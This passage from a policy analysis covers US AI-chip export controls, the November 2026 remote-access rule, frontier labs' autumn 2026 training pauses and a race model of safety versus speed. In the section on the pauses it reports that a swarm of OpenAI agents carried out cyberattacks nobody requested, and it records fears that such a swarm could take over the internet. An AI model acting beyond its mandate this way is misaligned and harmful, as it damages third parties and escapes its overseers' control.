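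Economists could test whether unstable controls sped up substitution by comparing Chinese spending on AI chips and their software, where US rules changed direction, with spending on chipmaking tools, where they did not. If spending on chips and software accelerated more after mid-2025, instability would be a plausible cause. But Beijing began discouraging purchases of American chips in the same months, so the test would also need to separate the effect of the US reversals from that of Beijing's response.

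## Rules for third countries and rented computing: from the AI Diffusion Rule to November 2026

Chinese companies that could not import Nvidia's best chips could buy Huawei's or rent American chips in a third country's data centre, and until November 2026 US export controls generally did not stop them from renting. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have capped the supply of chips to many of those countries and given Washington a rough count of where the chips went. The Commerce Department decided not to enforce it, left it in the regulations for eighteen months and then replaced it with a narrower rule aimed mainly at Chinese customers.

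### Licences for every country

The AI Diffusion Rule required a licence to send an advanced AI chip to any foreign country. The Bureau of Industry and Security cited public reports that Chinese companies were buying chips through foreign subsidiaries. It also wanted "visibility into the locations, end users, and end uses" of advanced chips.

The rule put countries into three tiers. Companies based in 18 partner countries and territories, including Japan, Taiwan, Germany and the United Kingdom, could still buy chips without applying for a license if they certified that they would meet certain conditions. China and the other countries under a US arms embargo still faced a presumption of denial. The rest of the world, including Singapore, Malaysia, India, Switzerland and Poland, received quotas.

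BIS set the quotas in total processing performance (TPP). Nvidia's H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so the limits convert to numbers of chips:

| Limit for middle-tier countries | TPP | Equivalent in H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Orders that needed no licence, per buyer per year | 26,900,000 | 1,700 |
| Each country's quota for 2025 to 2027 | 790,000,000 | 50,000 |
| One validated company in one country, early 2025 | 633,000,000 | 40,000 |
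| One validated company in one country, 2027 | 5,064,000,000 | 320,000 |

Once a country had used up its quota, BIS would refuse further licences. A government could get up to double the quota by giving Washington security assurances. A company that wanted more chips could apply to become a validated end user, which meant accepting security conditions for its data centres and a review by several agencies. The company's allowance did not count against the country's quota. BIS set these allowances to keep the companies' clusters about a year behind those it expected developers to need for the most advanced models.

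Companies from partner countries could apply for a single approval to build data centres around the world. They had to keep at least 75 percent of their computing power inside the partner group and could put no more than 7 percent in any one country outside it. US companies also had to keep at least half of theirs in the United States.

The rule also covered rented computing and trained models. A buyer in a partner country had to certify that it would not rent outsiders enough computing power to train a closed model with 10^26 operations. Training such a model would take about 32,000 H100s three months if the chips ran at 40 percent of their top 16-bit speed. Sending its weights abroad also required a licence, which BIS would normally refuse for destinations outside the partner countries. The rule exempted models that anyone could download, and closed models less capable than the best downloadable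 ones.

The AI Diffusion Rule was the closest thing to a worldwide licensing system for AI chips. It covered every destination, used one unit of measurement and made larger supplies conditional on security. BIS planned to add up the purchase orders attached to licence applications, compare them with each country's quota and publish the totals. An international agreement to ration computing power would need many of the same rules and procedures.

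But one government wrote the rule and could withdraw it. BIS set three years of quotas to give companies predictability, but Commerce dropped the rule after four months. The count would also have been incomplete, because it started in January 2025 and tracked orders rather than chips.

### Eighteen months on the books

Commerce called the rule "overly complex, overly bureaucratic" and promised a much simpler one, according to the law firm Jenner & Block's *What’s Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*. Morrison Foerster notes that industry and allied governments had also protested. The complaint about complexity was fair, since the rule combined country quotas, company allowances and several new licence exceptions. But dropping the rule also meant giving up its count of chips.

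The simpler replacement took a long time. BIS sent a final rule to the White House for review on February 26, 2026, and withdrew it about two weeks later, according to *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026), a post on the blog Chemical Facility Security News. The final rule's stated purpose was to rescind parts of the old rule and create a "more streamlined framework" for sending American AI technology abroad.

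Commerce was unclear about whether it had rescinded the rule in May 2025. It "announced" a rescission in the web version of its press release but "initiated" one in the PDF, and later told the GAO that it had only started the process. The GAO found that Commerce should have submitted the non-enforcement policy to Congress, which left the policy's legal standing in doubt. The law firm Pillsbury wrote that companies had to make "risk-based decisions for compliance". In practice, they had to judge how likely BIS was to reverse the policy.

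The decision also cast doubt on an older restriction. Since November 2023, a Chinese company's foreign subsidiaries had needed a licence to receive advanced chips. The AI Diffusion Rule moved that requirement into its own worldwide licensing provision, so when Commerce stopped enforcing the provision, exporters began asking whether the requirement still applied. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), issued on May 31, confirmed that it did. It also allowed legitimate data centre operators to keep using the chips they already had "until further notice".

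### How renting worked

BIS concluded in 2009 that selling computing capacity over a network was not subject to export controls, and it confirmed that view in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The question had little to do with advanced AI then, but by the 2020s this interpretation meant that a Malaysian company could buy H100s, install them in Johor and rent them to a Chinese developer, who could send in code and data over the internet and get a trained model back. The export controls on chips did not apply because no chip entered China.

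A Chinese company could therefore use chips abroad that it needed a licence to own. Data centres in Singapore could lawfully provide computing power to Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent until the November 2026 rule, according to *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* (Garekar, 2026).

A rented chip works as well for training as an owned one, which is the main argument for controlling both. The argument for tolerating rentals is that they give Washington more leverage. A company cannot stockpile rented hours, and the operator can cut off its access, whereas an H200 in a Chinese data centre keeps working after a ban. But the company keeps any model it has already trained, so a cut-off affects only the models it has yet to finish.

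By November 2026, the administration was restricting rentals while still defending its licences to sell H200s to China. It is hard to justify doing both by leverage alone. The combination makes more sense if officials cared about the number and type of chips involved, since the H200 policy excluded Nvidia's newer chips, which operators abroad could rent out.

### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a cloud company under investigation in the United States and Singapore, bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips and built data centres across South-East Asia. Ang (2026), in *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*, puts the alleged shipments to Chinese companies at more than $7.5 billion. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, cites reports of $12 billion in deals, in which only some of the chips may have gone to China. Megaspeed denies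 wrongdoing and says it is cooperating with US inspections.

If Megaspeed's chips stayed in South-East Asia and Chinese companies used them remotely, the rentals themselves were probably lawful at the time. Sending the chips to China without a licence would have been illegal. Public evidence does not show which happened. Indonesian officials who raided a Megaspeed subsidiary found server racks without graphics processors, which suggests that nobody had installed the chips there but does not show where they went.

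On November 23, 2026, BIS added Megaspeed and six other companies in Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand to the Entity List. It cited a "significant risk" that they would divert advanced computing hardware but did not describe a specific case or explain how the seven were connected, according to 日本時事新聞's *米商務省、Megaspeedなど7社をエンティティリストに* (2026), a Japanese news report based on the published rule. A listing requires reasonable cause for concern, not a finding that a company broke the law.

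The penalty is still severe, because the seven companies now need a licence for every item under US export controls, with a presumption of denial. The agencies that run the list can add a company by majority vote but must agree unanimously to remove one, so a listing is harder to undo than most licensing decisions.

The AI Diffusion Rule would probably have made purchases on this scale difficult. At about $35,000 per chip, the late-2025 price for chips in H200 servers, $7.5 billion would buy about 214,000 chips, more than four times one middle-tier country's three-year quota. Megaspeed could have spread its orders across several countries, bought some chips before the quotas began or applied for validated status. But an application would have required a security review, and larger orders would have appeared in the country totals.

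### The rule of November 2026

BIS released its rule on remote access on November 16, and it took effect three days later without prior notice or comment. Morrison Foerster explains that the rule requires a licence to export or transfer advanced chips anywhere in the world if the supplier knows that they will go into a data centre providing "significant" computing power to certain companies. Those companies have their headquarters, or an ultimate parent company, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The rule does not treat renting as an export.

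"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 TPP in total. An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so the threshold is about 760 H100s. That is equivalent to about 330 of Nvidia's newer B200s, or less than 1 percent of the estimated capacity of Huawei's Horinger site.

The threshold is far below what a developer needs to train a frontier model. At the 40 percent efficiency assumed above, 760 H100s would take more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations. Even 10^25 operations, the level at which the EU's AI Act adds duties, would take just over a year. The low limit makes sense mainly as a way to stop companies from splitting a large cluster into smaller rentals.

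BIS also counts "linked" data centres together if they share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as one system. A developer that wanted 32,000 H100s for a training run would need more than 40 sites below the threshold, and connecting them for the run would probably make them linked. Serving a finished model is easier to divide among sites, because each can answer different users. The rule should therefore restrict training more than inference, although the details of how BIS will add up computing power are still open to comment.

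An operator that bought chips for another purpose needs a licence to start renting more than the threshold to Chinese companies. The rule exempts recommendation systems for online shops and social media.

Data centres that already exceeded the threshold have 90 days from November 19, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a licence. Those that continue without one "could face future export restrictions". The US government is using access to future chips to control how operators use the chips they already own. The threat is strongest against operators that plan to keep buying American hardware.

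The rule also requires licences to send advanced chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, where officials see "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion" (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). BIS reviews these applications case by case. Shipments to US-headquartered companies are exempt, subject to monthly reports. Malaysia and Thailand had some warning, because BIS had said in May 2025 that it planned new licence requirements for them (日本時事新聞).

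The same document formally rescinded most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including the control on model weights. It kept the older rule's claim of worldwide authority over advanced chips made abroad with US technology, and an exception for companies that make or develop such chips.

The new rule makes US permission harder to rely on. BIS said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." A company seeking a lasting assurance may now need to persuade officials outside BIS, the agency that issues its licences.

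Morrison Foerster also calls the rule's statements about the legality of earlier data centre projects with Chinese remote users "contestable". Operators could cite the 2009 and 2014 opinions to argue that they had followed BIS's own reading of the law. If BIS penalised them anyway, other companies would have less reason to trust its future guidance.

### How China and the host countries responded

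China objected the day after BIS released the rule. Its foreign ministry called the restrictions "typical economic coercion" and said they violated understandings between the two countries, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted, as reported in Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). Stanciuc (2026) noted in *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs* that China's response came days before a meeting between Presidents Trump and Xi. The summit took place in Shenzhen the same week.

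The host governments were much more accommodating. Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said data centres should comply, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). After the Entity List additions, his ministry arranged for operators to be told not to host or serve the seven companies. A Thai vice minister said Thailand was "prepared" and would examine data centres more closely, and Indonesia asked its industry about the likely effects.

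Singapore said it was studying the rule and looking for ways to give its companies "trusted access" to chips. Its home affairs ministry also complained that US law enforcement had done little to help its chip investigations despite repeated requests, as Garekar reports.

Malaysia has a lot to lose, having attracted nearly $100 billion of data centre investment since 2021. Data centres and cloud computing made up 35 percent of the investments it approved in the first nine months of 2026. Samuel Tan, a property consultant, said in *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (Mustaffa, 2026) that investors had become more selective but had not left. He expected projects that depended on Chinese customers to have trouble raising money.

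One unnamed former manager of a Malaysian data centre project told Mustaffa that up to half of the signed future capacity in South-East Asia "may not happen". The same source said operators often reserve more electricity than they are sure to need because locking in the price can be worth the penalty, so some of that capacity might never have opened under the old rules either.

### What operators can rely on

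The requirements for a Malaysian-owned data centre changed several times within two years:

| Period | Buying advanced chips | Renting them to Chinese companies |
|---|---|---|
| Before January 2025 | No licence needed | No licence needed |
| January to May 2025 | Licences and quotas due to apply from May 15 | No licence needed |
| May 2025 to November 2026 | Licence required on paper but not enforced | No licence needed, according to BIS's earlier opinions |
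| From November 19, 2026 | Licence needed, with case-by-case review | Licence needed above 12,000,000 TPP |

An operator that spent early 2025 preparing for the AI Diffusion Rule probably wasted much of the effort, while one that ignored it lost nothing, so companies have a reason to wait before complying with the next rule. The AI Diffusion Rule was an interim rule, and Ang reports that Serene Nah, who runs the Asia-Pacific business of the American data centre company Digital Realty, said of the new rule at a roundtable on November 17, "It's still an interim rule."

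Yet the host governments did not wait, which suggests that they still take US threats seriously despite the earlier reversal. They have few other sources of advanced chips, especially since Huawei paused its international plans in September 2026. The November rule also includes a warning that countries tolerating evasion could face import restrictions, so ignoring the rule would put more than their data centres at risk.

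American assurances look weaker without the AI Diffusion Rule, which at least offered host countries more chips in return for security commitments, on published terms. Commerce dropped the rule before any government had much chance to test whether Washington would honour those terms. Under case-by-case review, officials can reward a cooperative country, but that country can't be sure how many chips it will get. A data centre takes many years to earn back its cost, so lenders have good reason to worry about a permission that could change within months.

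The exemption for US-headquartered companies gives host countries one fairly safe option, which is to let Amazon, Microsoft or Google build their data centres. Garekar expects a two-tier market in Singapore, with stricter licensing for local operators. Such a market would make supervision easier, because a few large American companies would control more of the chips. It would also leave host countries more dependent on decisions in Washington.

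### Who uses which chips

Under the AI Diffusion Rule, BIS would have learned mostly about chip buyers. It would have had an application for each large order outside the partner countries and a record of validated companies' data centres. It would have learned less about the people using the chips, except where a licence or certification set conditions on rentals.

The November rule addresses users more directly but covers fewer of them. Operators must find out who directly and indirectly owns their customers, since a Chinese company could rent through a subsidiary or a shell company. BIS will learn about the larger Chinese rentals from licence applications, and the monthly reports will show which US-headquartered companies receive chips in the five countries. But an operator in another country does not have to apply under the new data centre requirement if it has no Chinese customers or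 keeps their total below the threshold.

Much of the information will therefore stay with the operators. BIS will learn more about companies that apply for licences than about those that hide a customer's ownership. Huawei's use of shell companies to order dies from TSMC shows how badly ownership checks can fail. Operators may also drop Chinese customers rather than apply, which would reduce rentals to those customers but leave BIS with no licence record of who uses the chips next.

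This falls well short of the chip registry a treaty would need, which would have to cover American and Chinese developers alike. Whether the November rule requires a licence depends on whether the customer is Chinese and how much computing power it rents. A US company could train a far larger model in the same Malaysian data centre without needing a licence under the remote-access provision.

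## The AI laboratories' slowdown of autumn 2026 and the effect of controls on racing

The November 2026 rule limited how much Chinese developers could train on rented American chips. By then the leading American developers had slowed some of their own work, because they thought AI was advancing faster than they could make it safe. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued that American companies can slow down only as much as their lead over China allows, and that Washington should therefore keep advanced chips from China. His critics think that this approach will make both countries hurry.

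### Pauses at OpenAI and an essay from Anthropic

OpenAI was the first to act, pausing some of its most advanced training in August and shifting resources to safety, as Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. The company gave two reasons in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. First, a swarm of its agents had carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for, in an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Second, it had early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach the company's "Critical" level of hacking ability.

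OpenAI again stopped training its most advanced models from September 20 to October 1, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk*. During that pause, it delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, but the company's head of safety systems said it "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published the same day, called for developers to document safety before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success.

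Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) on September 12. In January he had thought a slowdown impossible because autocracies would carry on regardless, as Puel (2026) recalls in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l'IA (texte intégral)*. In the essay, he says he changed his mind because AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI, and because he feared that within six to 12 months a swarm like OpenAI's could take over the entire internet.

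He proposed that every frontier company give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and that democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) describes the essay as announcing a slowdown, but the step Anthropic committed to on its own in September, admitting the evaluators, does not directly slow AI development.

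On November 30, Anthropic said it would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one, and would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks (Parekh 2026, *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*). Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from large amounts of data.

Both companies also had business reasons to slow down. OpenAI was so short of computing power in September that it stopped taking new subscribers for its $200 ChatGPT plan, as Siddiqui (2026) notes in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*. Thompson (2026), in *Frontier Overhangs*, argues that the leading laboratories could use the time to catch up with the consequences of their own rapid progress. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the commercial race when it proposed slowing down. These motives make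 a short pause weak evidence that a company would give up something valuable for safety, though they don't make the safety concerns false.

### A lead that pays for caution

Amodei thinks a slowdown in democracies should be "limited by the lead" that their companies hold over Chinese projects. If the slowdown exceeds that lead, he says, Chinese developers will pull ahead, run the same risks of losing control of AI, and perhaps gain military dominance. Shultz (2026) quotes this passage in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China* and objects that Amodei offers no evidence that Chinese developers care less about losing control.

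To widen America's lead, Amodei asked Washington to keep powerful chips and chipmaking tools out of China, and to act against smugglers and Chinese use of data centres abroad, according to Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. He also wanted stronger security at AI companies and action against unauthorised distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one. He expected these measures together to increase the lead significantly over the next three to five years.

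Controls can improve safety in this way only if the lead is real and lasts long enough to plan around. The companies must also know roughly how large it is, and use it to be more cautious rather than to build a better product.

Whether the lead is real depends partly on what one measures. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) notes that one country could have the best model while the other has more AI in its factories and weapons. The gap between the best models is the relevant one for Amodei's purpose, because a slowdown would let Chinese models catch up. Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

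The pauses so far have been much shorter than a seven-month lead. OpenAI's second one lasted 12 days, and a six-week delay uses up about a fifth of the lead. But Amodei hopes to gain "an extra year or two" for safety work before AI reaches critical levels of capability. By his own rule, a seven-month lead is too short for that, so the controls would have to lengthen it by five to 17 months.

The US may be able to slow down more than its lead in calendar months suggests. If Chinese developers learn partly from American models, as Washington alleges and Beijing denies, a US pause would slow them too. But the lead may also overstate how much the US could slow down, because rivals can more easily catch up with a laboratory that has stopped releasing models.

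Lifland (2026), of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, argues in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that the plan is too modest. He says that making the risk very small requires many years of slowdown, while the American lead is "nowhere near that long". If he is right, no plausible chip policy could provide enough time, and the United States would need an agreement with China, but steady controls could make a real difference if one or two years would be enough.

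Nobody has settled how companies should use the lead that chip controls give them. Leicht (2026) complains in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that no one knows what pacing means or how to carry it out. Even if a country enforces the controls perfectly, its companies could use the extra months to train larger models.

### Why a lead could make both sides hurry

A government that expects its advantage from chip controls to be temporary also has a reason to reach powerful AI before that advantage ends. In an earlier essay on the controls, Amodei wrote that keeping millions of chips from China might leave the world "at least temporarily" unipolar, with only the United States and its allies holding the most powerful models, according to ArnoldIT's *A Case for Export Controls in the Wake of Deepseek Kerfuffle* (2025).

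China may feel even more pressure. Bauschard cites a 2025 FP Analytics report, which warned that if Chinese leaders thought American companies were close to human-level AI, they might act against Taiwan or disrupt the American effort before the advantage became permanent. A less drastic response would be for Chinese developers to train as much as possible while they can still get chips.

The Chinese government took Amodei's proposal as hostile. Its foreign ministry called his warning fearmongering, according to The News International's *China hits back at Anthropic CEO's AI slowdown call* (2026). Xiang Ligang, a Chinese telecoms observer, said Amodei contradicts himself by seeking China's cooperation while trying to slow its development, as quoted in Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026).

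In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei describes his international step as seeking coordination with China while "holding the line on export controls". The two aims are compatible in principle, since a country can restrict a rival's supplies and still bargain with it. But Amodei gave Beijing no reason to expect that slowing down would lead to looser controls.

Lifland would put the steps in a different order. He wants American developers to pause first, partly to show Beijing that they are serious, and Washington to negotiate next. He would turn to ways of slowing China down only if talks failed and China seemed determined to race. His approach risks giving up part of the lead at the start, but it makes the pressure on China depend on its behavior.

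### A race model with numbers

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman describe each team in an AI race by its capability, c, and its chosen level of safety, s, which runs from 0 to 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, so taking more care slows a team down. The winner's s is also the probability that its AI causes no disaster.

A team receives 1 if it wins safely and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival wins safely, the team receives 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. A team doesn't mind who wins when e is 0, and considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster when e is 1.

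Suppose both of two teams know that one is ahead by a gap of Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the team behind can accept defeat and expect s(1 − e). It can also cut its own safety to just below s − Δ, win, and expect about s − Δ. Overtaking pays if

s − Δ > s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > Δ/e

The leader can therefore be as careful as s = Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1, without giving its rival a reason to overtake. The risk of disaster is 1 − s:

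| Gap between the teams (Δ) | Risk of disaster if e = 0.5 | Risk of disaster if e = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 80% | 90% |
| 0.2 | 60% | 80% |
| 0.4 | 20% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 50% |

The risk falls down each column because the leader takes more care as the gap grows, and this is the case for export controls. But enmity matters just as much. If controls double the gap from 0.2 to 0.4 and also double enmity from 0.5 to 1, the risk stays at 60 percent. China's angry response to Amodei suggests that controls could raise enmity in practice, though a ministry's statements are a poor guide to how Chinese developers would weigh an American victory against a disaster.

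The gap in this model is between the leader and its closest rival, which may be in the same country. If two American companies are only 0.05 apart and a Chinese company is 0.4 behind the leader, with enmity of 0.5 between all of them, the leader can maintain a safety level of only 0.1. The risk is therefore 90 percent. Controls that push the Chinese company back to 0.5 do not reduce this risk, because the other American company is still close behind.

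If the two American companies agree on a common level of safety, only the Chinese company can force them to hurry. The risk then falls to 20 percent without the extra controls and to zero with them. Enmity may be lower between American companies than between countries, which would reduce the danger at home. Even so, chip controls can do little to make American laboratories more cautious until those laboratories stop racing each other.

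Altman seems to have had the domestic race in mind when he wrote in September that "No amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness" (ABC News). *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026) reports that he had also raised the idea of a joint voluntary pause with rival laboratories and that he endorsed Amodei's essay within hours. Amodei warned that some forms of coordination between companies are "legally challenging" and need government support.

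### What teams know about each other

Armstrong and colleagues also found, to their surprise, that better information can make a race more dangerous. In one example, two teams have capabilities drawn at random between 0 and 0.4, and enmity of 0.5. If neither team knows its own capability or its rival's, each chooses a safety level of 0.4, and the risk of disaster is 60 percent. If both know the gap between them, safety averages about 0.27 and the risk rises to about 73 percent. A team that knows neither capability loses only a little of its chance of winning by taking slightly more care, but when two teams know they are close, a small difference in care can decide the race.

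Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager revisited this result in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2023). In their model, the better performer does not always win, and they vary how much a small lead improves a team's chances of winning. They found that races are usually more dangerous when small leads matter a lot. They also found that revealing capabilities can reduce or increase the overall risk, because teams compete less when they learn they are far apart and harder when they learn they are close.

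This complicates the condition that companies should know the size of their lead. An American laboratory needs a good estimate to decide how long it can safely pause. But if the estimate turns out to be two months instead of seven, publishing it could make everyone rush. Secrecy is also risky, because a company that overestimates its rival may cut safety work needlessly.

### When policy keeps moving the gap

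Neither model includes a government that widens and narrows the gap during the race. Extending them to include one takes some care, because the effect of a change depends on when the developers learn of it.

If competitors see the gap before choosing how careful to be, large swings in it raise the average risk. In the table, a steady gap of 0.4 with enmity of 0.5 gives a 20 percent risk. If policy is instead equally likely to leave a gap of 0.1 or 0.7 when the race is decided, the average gap is still 0.4, but the risk is 80 percent with the smaller gap and zero with the larger, or 40 percent on average. A lead beyond 0.5 adds no safety because the leader is already as careful as it can be, so it can't make up for the months when the lead is small. Swings that keep the gap below 0.5 don't change the average risk.

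If developers must choose before they know what the government will do, uncertainty could even make them more careful, as it did in the example with random capabilities. This is the best theoretical argument that unstable controls might be harmless.

But in both models, each team chooses its safety level once. Real developers can also change when they train. Suppose a Chinese company values three more months of safety testing at 10 million yuan, and would lose 50 million if a cut-off came before it finished its training run. It would expect to gain by skipping the tests if it thought a cut-off in those months was more than 20 percent likely.

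This pressure is strongest on companies that rent computing. A company that owns its chips and fears a ban has reason to buy more, but little reason to train sooner, while a company that rents could lose access in the middle of a run. The November rule sets a licensing deadline of February 17, 2027, and some Chinese customers of existing data centres may bring training runs forward to finish before then, with less testing beforehand.

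American developers face a similar calculation when they expect Washington to loosen controls. A company that could reach its goal before the rules change has a reason to hurry while its lead is large. Hurrying doesn't help a company whose goal is years away, but that company can't count on keeping its lead, because the government may loosen the controls first. Both companies therefore have less reason to plan a long slowdown around the controls.

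These arguments suggest that changing the controls does the most harm when the change is predictable, large and close to an important training run. Steady controls would avoid the problem, and so would tying changes to a rival's conduct, since the rival could then act to prevent a cut-off.

### What developers have said and done

Chinese executives have said that chip controls slow them down. According to CSIS's *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek said in July 2024 that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem", and Wang Qi of Tencent said in May 2025 that tighter controls would widen the gap in the short term. Liang also said that the restrictions force Chinese companies to use two to four times as much computing power for the same results. China's premier, Li Qiang, has also named the controls as a major constraint, according to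 the Council on Foreign Relations.

These statements mostly predate Huawei's recent growth, and executives who want cheaper chips or more state support have a reason to complain. Still, the statements fit the hardware estimates. In Senate testimony in June 2026, Feith (2026) said that China's best AI chips were falling further behind American ones, largely because of controls.

The gap between American and Chinese models is much smaller than the gap in computing power. One explanation is that Chinese laboratories responded to the chip shortage by making their models more efficient, as Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* describes. Controls can therefore widen the American lead in chips much more than the lead in models, but only a lead in models gives American companies time to pause.

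The timing of the American pauses gives little support to the idea that laboratories adjust their caution to chip policy. BIS made no major change to its chip rules between the end of May and November 19, 2026, a period in which OpenAI paused twice and Amodei published his first essay. Chinese companies were receiving their first H200s around August, so if American laboratories slowed down only when controls made their lead feel secure, they would have had little reason to start then. OpenAI attributed its pauses to its own agents' misconduct and Astra's hacking ability.

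Anthropic's delay in pretraining came closer in time to a rule change, since Amodei announced it 11 days after the remote-access rule took effect. But he presented it as an early step towards the legislation he wanted, and he had been arguing for a slowdown since September. A few months of evidence from two companies can't rule out an effect of controls, but it suggests that incidents inside the laboratories had a stronger and faster effect.

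There is less evidence about caution in China. Stockpiling shows that Chinese companies bought chips earlier when they feared a cut-off, but it does not show that they skipped safety work. A useful study would compare how long Chinese developers test models before release in the months before and after an announced restriction. Researchers could try this in the period up to February 17, 2027, if the companies publish enough about their testing.

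### Laboratories and the politics of controls

Anthropic has pressed for strict controls for years. In December 2025, its representative Chhabra (2025) told a Senate committee that access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools was the "most significant, controllable factor" that could help China close the gap. Anthropic also attributes part of democracies' lead in computing to the controls. In September 2026, it left a large technology trade group that was trying to soften new chip bills.

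OpenAI took a similar position in March 2025, telling the administration that it supported "strict export controls" on China. By June 2026 its proposed federal framework had only one line on strengthening controls, which did not name China. By October 2026 it had stopped pressing for them altogether, according to *OpenAI goes quiet on China chip controls, in a win for Nvidia* (Stan, 2026). The story comes from Politico, which relied on congressional aides and lobbyists. One lobbyist said there was "no appetite to challenge the president at this moment".

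OpenAI also had financial reasons for silence. Nvidia completed a $30 billion investment in the company in February 2026, and in August it agreed to guarantee up to $105 billion for the first phase of a data centre that OpenAI will lease. Anthropic's position also suits its business, because Chinese models that anyone can download compete with its own. Neither company's lobbying is good evidence about whether controls make AI safer.

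OpenAI's silence matters more for whether the controls will last. Members of Congress who wanted to write tighter limits into the annual defence bill had counted on its support, and their task is harder without it. A laboratory planning a year-long slowdown that relies on a chip lead would have to trust the US government to maintain that lead throughout, even though one of the largest American developers no longer seems willing to ask for this publicly.

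## Chip controls in the US-China trade truce and the AI talks of 2025 and 2026

Laboratories cannot count on a lead from chip controls if the US government is willing to trade those controls away. Since mid-2025 it has lifted one restriction and suspended another in trade talks with China. Its main concern in those talks was the supply of rare earths. In 2026 the two governments began to discuss AI risks, but nothing they have announced makes China's access to chips depend on how it develops AI.

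### Design software as the first concession

Engineers use electronic design automation (EDA) software to lay out a chip's circuits, simulate them and check for faults before the chip is manufactured. The two largest suppliers, Synopsys and Cadence, are American. In late May 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security sent EDA companies letters restricting their business in China, with little warning or detail, according to The Strategist's *US alters tech policy, puts chips on the table* (2025). Some Chinese customers regained access to the companies' servers in early June, shortly after Presidents Trump and Xi spoke by phone. On July 3 the press reported that the Commerce Department had lifted the restrictions, apparently as part of a deal reached in trade talks in Geneva and London.

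The United States wanted China to relax its own export controls. In April 2025, China began requiring export licences for several rare earths, a group of metals used in strong magnets, and for the magnets themselves. China refines most of the world's supply, so American manufacturers had few other suppliers. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that lifting chip restrictions was "all part of a mosaic" in the negotiations.

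Around the time of the London talks, National Economic Council director Kevin Hassett said that high-end chips were not open to negotiation. Eleven days after the reports about EDA software, Nvidia announced that it expected licences for the H20.

The EDA restrictions lasted about six weeks, too short to hold back Chinese chip design much. Either officials meant them as leverage from the start, or they gave up a security aim when they saw a chance of a trade deal. The Strategist warned that concessions would encourage Beijing to ask for more. But that summer the administration also threatened to revoke the waivers that let Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC send American chipmaking technology to their factories in China.

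Software is easier than chips to use in bargaining, because a supplier can cut off a customer's access to its servers and restore it within days. Being so easy to cut off also gives Chinese designers a reason to look for a domestic supplier.

### The Affiliates Rule and the rare-earth controls

Until September 29, 2025, a company on the Entity List could often keep buying American goods through a separately incorporated subsidiary, because the listing did not automatically cover such subsidiaries. The Affiliates Rule extended the licence requirement to any company at least 50 percent owned by listed ones. Listed owners' shares were added together, so a sale to a company owned 30 percent by one listed firm and 20 percent by another would need a licence. Exporters therefore had to find out who owned their customers, sometimes through several layers of companies.

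The rule made little difference to sales of the best AI chips, which already needed a licence for any buyer in China. It mattered more for the many tools, parts and programs that unlisted subsidiaries could still buy freely.

On October 9, ten days after the Affiliates Rule took effect, China's commerce ministry announced much wider controls on rare earths. They covered some goods made outside China if Chinese rare earths accounted for as little as 0.1 percent of their value. The United States claims similar authority over foreign-made chips that depend on American technology. Such detailed controls probably took longer than ten days to write, so the rule may have affected their timing more than their content.

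Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, on October 30. Under the truce that followed, China suspended its October controls for a year, and the United States suspended the Affiliates Rule for the same period. The rule had been in force for only 42 days. People outside government also saw the Entity List as negotiable. In an unofficial dialogue that ended on October 30, American and Chinese delegates named it, along with tariffs and rare earths, as a possible subject for high-level talks (National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, 2026).

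### From a one-year truce to a two-month one

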